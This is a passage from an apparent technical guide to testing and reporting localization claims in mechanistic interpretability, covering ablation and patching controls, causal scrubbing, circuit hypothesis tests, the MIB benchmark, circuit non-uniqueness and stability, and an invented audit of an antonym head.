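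One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But a linear map can still connect unrelated things. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a direction that mixes this neuron with the one controlling the verb's number can make the subject's gender seem to determine whether the model uses "is" or "are".

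Unlike the dormant neuron in the earlier example, the number direction is active on ordinary sentences, and the error is to connect it to gender. The paper reports similar false features in real models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the imagined model, whole-state patching would reveal the mistake, because copying the entire state from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" also copies the fact that the subject is singular, so the verb remains "is".

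## How should a localization claim be tested and reported?

Neurons can pass most of the usual checks without carrying any information about the question a model is answering. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B mainly by how much zeroing them hurt performance on questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and the same neurons mattered for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with their values from other capital-city questions, the lead barely changed. Each neuron's activation was nearly constant across questions, like the unit in the earlier example that always outputs 10.

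### A procedure

1. State the claim and the rival explanation it has to beat. The random control rules out the rival that any 12 neurons would do the same damage. It doesn't rule out the rival that these neurons send a constant that the model needs, which takes activations from other questions. Thresholds for success also belong here, before any results are in.
2. Match the replacement, prompts and unit to the claim. A claim about which heads carry a name's identity calls for prompts that differ only in the name. Miller and colleagues add that a circuit defined by edges needs edge ablation, and one defined at certain token positions needs ablation at those positions. Otherwise the experiment tests a different claim.
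3. Screen with gradients and confirm with measured patches. Patch a random sample of low-ranked units as well as the top of the list, to catch what the estimates missed.
4. Ablate both the circuit and its complement, in both directions. Removing the circuit from a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and restoring it in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back. Removing everything else from a clean run should do no harm, and restoring everything else in a corrupted run should achieve nothing. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another, as single parts did in the OR and AND networks.
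5. Test groups as well as single parts, to catch redundancy. Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them.
6. Add the control that fits the rival, such as random units of the same kind, another task's circuit, a size-matched change or, for a learned direction, whole-state patching.
7. Repeat the search, not just the final test, with a second replacement and a second unit, since both choices can change which parts it finds.
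8. Test on prompts that played no part in the search, including reworded ones, and report the spread as well as the average.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 Redwood Research post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, describes a way to test a whole hypothesis in one resampling experiment. The hypothesis must name the parts that matter and what each represents. In the post's example, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines their results to determine whether either number is above 3, and part C and the third number don't matter.

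Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). The test works backward from the output.

1. D should represent that at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. Pick a random input for which this is also true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3. For B, pick one whose second number is 3 or less.
3. Use random inputs for C and for the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.
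4. Compute D from these pieces, let the rest of the model run, and score the output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
5. Repeat many times and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps change nothing that the model uses, so the loss stays the same. A hypothesis that lists only which parts matter, not what they represent, can be tested more simply by resampling everything outside the circuit.

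Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The hypothesis was that three heads pass information to the output. Adding a description of how two of them work recovered 88% of the performance, describing the third instead recovered 84%, and describing all three recovered 72%. For induction, where a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A", the textbook account recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow through more pathways raised this to 86%.

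A low score is evidence that the hypothesis leaves out something the model uses. But the full parenthesis test combined activations from up to 51 inputs, and some of the missing 28% may come from combinations that never occur naturally. A hypothesis that permits no swaps scores 100%, so a high score means little unless readers know how much the hypothesis rules out. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out heads working against the right answer.

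Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. The method is still useful for rejecting an explanation that is too simple, as with induction.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests and two flexible ones. The strict tests assume that the circuit is ideal and check for evidence against that assumption.

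- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the assumption is $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|<0.1$.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores across prompts.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate what an irrelevant edge does, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges.

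They applied these tests to two circuits in compiled Tracr models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Comparing years | fail | fail | fail |

About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for comparing years, could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

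A pass means only that the data didn't rule out an ideal circuit, and with few enough prompts almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit would pass if it scored 10 too high on half the prompts and 10 too low on the rest, but fail if it always scored 0.001 too low.

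A better way to support a claim of "no difference" is to choose a margin in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. Kousar and Zia set their margin at 0.10 percentage points of accuracy before their main runs, because equally valid shuffles of the same change typically differed by more than that.

The flexible tests reverse the burden of proof by requiring the circuit to beat random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits from the trained transformers did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The IOI circuit is therefore far from arbitrary, even though it fails every strict test.

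In the necessity test, replacing the IOI circuit's activations did more damage than replacing the entire model's when the replacements came from matched prompts, but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that replacing all the activations gives the model's normal response to the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit's mixes activations from two prompts. The amount of damage is therefore a poor measure of how complete a circuit is.

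### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also test a localization method on a model whose algorithm they already know. Tracr models provide an exact answer, although the X-Proportion example showed that the answer depends on the ablation. Mueller and colleagues also trained a transformer to implement a known IOI circuit for their MIB benchmark. They scored each method by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit.

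Edge attribution patching scored 0.73, and its best integrated-gradients variant scored 0.81. Patching single edges and measuring the effects scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for the measured patches, or that single-edge effects predict joint effects poorly. Too few examples would normally move a score towards 0.5, so it seems more likely that single-edge effects are poor predictors or that the method ranks negative effects incorrectly. Either way, exact measurements of single parts don't guarantee a correct circuit.

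Tracr models are tiny, and their designers chose the algorithm, so they leave out much of what makes real networks difficult and are a poor test of whether a method can handle backup heads or superposition. A method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model, although failure on them does show a problem with the method.

### The MIB benchmark

The rest of MIB uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. It fixes the prompt pairs and keeps a private test set, which for IOI contains new names. Besides the distance score described earlier, it reports the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A higher area is better, so a circuit scores higher if it favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

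*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. On IOI, its distance scores (where 0 is perfect) were 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, matching the best earlier methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

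Another team averaged the scores of four methods and reached an area of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, had more than twice the full model's preference for the right name. Such circuits do not describe the model faithfully, though they may be useful for finding parts that help with the task. Arad and colleagues found that no method was best overall, and many combinations of method and model have no result.

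A second track tests methods that locate a variable inside an activation, such as the country a city is in. A non-linear extension of DAS raised accuracy for that variable in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may itself be learning the variable instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem with random networks.

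MIB scores a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from matched prompts. The scores don't measure whether the circuit is specific to its task or whether another sample of prompts would give the same circuit. They also favour search methods that use the same replacement. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a distance score (lower is better) of 0.03 when it searched with activations from matched prompts and 0.29 when it used mean activations.

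### Is there only one circuit?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, object that benchmarks like these assume a single correct or smallest circuit. They searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Repeating the search produced 20 such circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as more were found. The researchers also found a circuit with just three edges.

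The results don't quite establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that several mechanisms support the task in the normal model. Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, although all but 96 edges of the second circuit remained. If both worked independently, one would expect the second to take over. The three-edge circuit is also too small for the mechanism that Wang and colleagues mapped, because even one path from the input through a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the output needs four edges. A trained search that zeroes nearly everything else may be finding shortcuts that the full model doesn't use. The experiment shows that sparsity and perfect accuracy are not enough to single out one circuit.

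The problem also arises in much smaller networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an exhaustive search of networks trained on Boolean functions, which found several circuits that made no errors and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

Yavuz found that different subsets of a single group of neurons could each change a model's answer. Three small models answered two-step questions. One question, for example, required working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before reaching the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz took the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, and copied them into the model's run on the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets of the 12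 neurons, with no neuron in common, could each change the answer.

Finding separate subsets doesn't necessarily mean there are separate mechanisms. If 12 neurons each lower the answer's lead by 1 and the lead is 3.5, any four of them flip the answer. The effects in this experiment were roughly additive. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases when the lead was below 4 and in 4 of 13 when it was higher, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

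### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Even if a task has one circuit, a search may not find it reliably. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated EAP-IG searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test, a bootstrap, they drew a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole search. They did this 100 times for each task and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped.

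| What changed | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of an edge varied across prompts by about half its mean, and gradient estimates often varied by more than their mean. The search settings also mattered. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the year-comparison circuit found with one setting had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

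Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. A single threshold is hard to apply to circuits of different sizes. Two circuits of seven edges that share five have an overlap of 0.56, though most people would call them similar. Some of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. The circuits for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more data or better estimates might remove it.

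Researchers should also report circuit overlap together with performance. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task shared an average of 30–66% of their top edges. Two circuits for tracking which attribute belongs to which entity had an overlap of 0.46. One of them reached only 39% faithfulness on the other's prompts, where the native circuit reached 93%. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scored 96% and the native circuit 108%, so the transferred circuit was closer to the full model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that small changes to the dataset leave the circuit unchanged.

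### An invented audit

In an invented example, a researcher claims that head 8.2 of a small language model performs the antonym task. Each original prompt, such as "The opposite of hot is", is matched with another, such as "The opposite of tall is". For this pair, the output measure is the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "short". Across all pairs, the measure averages 4.0 on the original prompts and −4.0 on the matched ones.

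| Test | Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Set the head to zero | 4.0 → 1.0 | The model needs something in the head's output, possibly a constant. |
| Set it to its mean over antonym prompts | 4.0 → 3.3 | Most of the damage from zeros came from losing the head's average output. |
| Patch it from the "tall" prompt | 4.0 → 2.6 | The head carries information about the word, and the answer depends on it. |
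| Do the same to 20 random heads, one at a time | 4.0 → 3.9 on average, 3.6 at lowest | An effect this large is unusual for a single head. |
| Restore it in the "tall" prompt | −4.0 → −2.7 | The head is not enough to bring the answer back. |
| Patch two later heads from the "tall" prompt, then all three | 4.0 → 3.1, then 0.6 | The heads probably back each other up, so single patches understate their importance. |
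| Patch it from "Another word for hot is" | lead of "cold" over "warm": 3.0 → 2.9 | There is little sign that the head carries the instruction to give an opposite. |
| Patch it between questions about capital cities | lead of the right city: 5.0 → 3.5 | The head is not specific to antonyms. |
| Repeat the "tall" patch with "Hot is the opposite of" | 4.0 → 3.9 | The result depends on the wording. |
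| Look at the "tall" patch prompt by prompt | median fall 0.6, but over 5 on a tenth of prompts | A minority of prompts accounts for much of the average. |

The researcher can claim that, with the original wording, head 8.2 is one of at least three partly redundant heads that carry the word's identity to the answer, and that other tasks use it too. The claim that the head performs the antonym task fails, mainly because the only test that changed the instruction had almost no effect. A paper that reported only the first and fourth tests would have looked convincing.

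### What to report

To repeat a localization result, other researchers need the following.

- The exact model and numerical precision. Yavuz's 16-bit runs differed by up to 0.5 logits when only the batch size and caching changed.
- The definition of a unit, including whether a neuron's activation comes before or after the activation function, and the full list of units in the circuit.
- The replacement values, the reference set behind any average, and whether that set overlaps with the test data. Kousar and Zia's did, so they rescored their results without the shared images, and no effect changed by more than 0.024 points.
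- The prompts or the code that generates them, how they were paired, and which ones the researchers excluded.
- The token positions, the direction of the patch, whether the experiment replaced the circuit or its complement, and anything held fixed, such as attention weights or normalization.
- The output measure as a formula, including whether averaging came before or after division.
- The search method with all its settings, random seeds and cutoffs, and which data the researchers used for the search and which for the test.
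- The controls, how the researchers drew them, and how many they drew.
- Scores for the intact model, the fully ablated model, the circuit and its complement, with confidence intervals, the spread across prompts and the worst cases. If the researchers tested many units, they should also state how they corrected for chance findings.
- The circuit's size and its average overlap across bootstrap samples.
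- The alternative replacements and units that the researchers tried, including those that weakened the result, and any decision they made after seeing the data.
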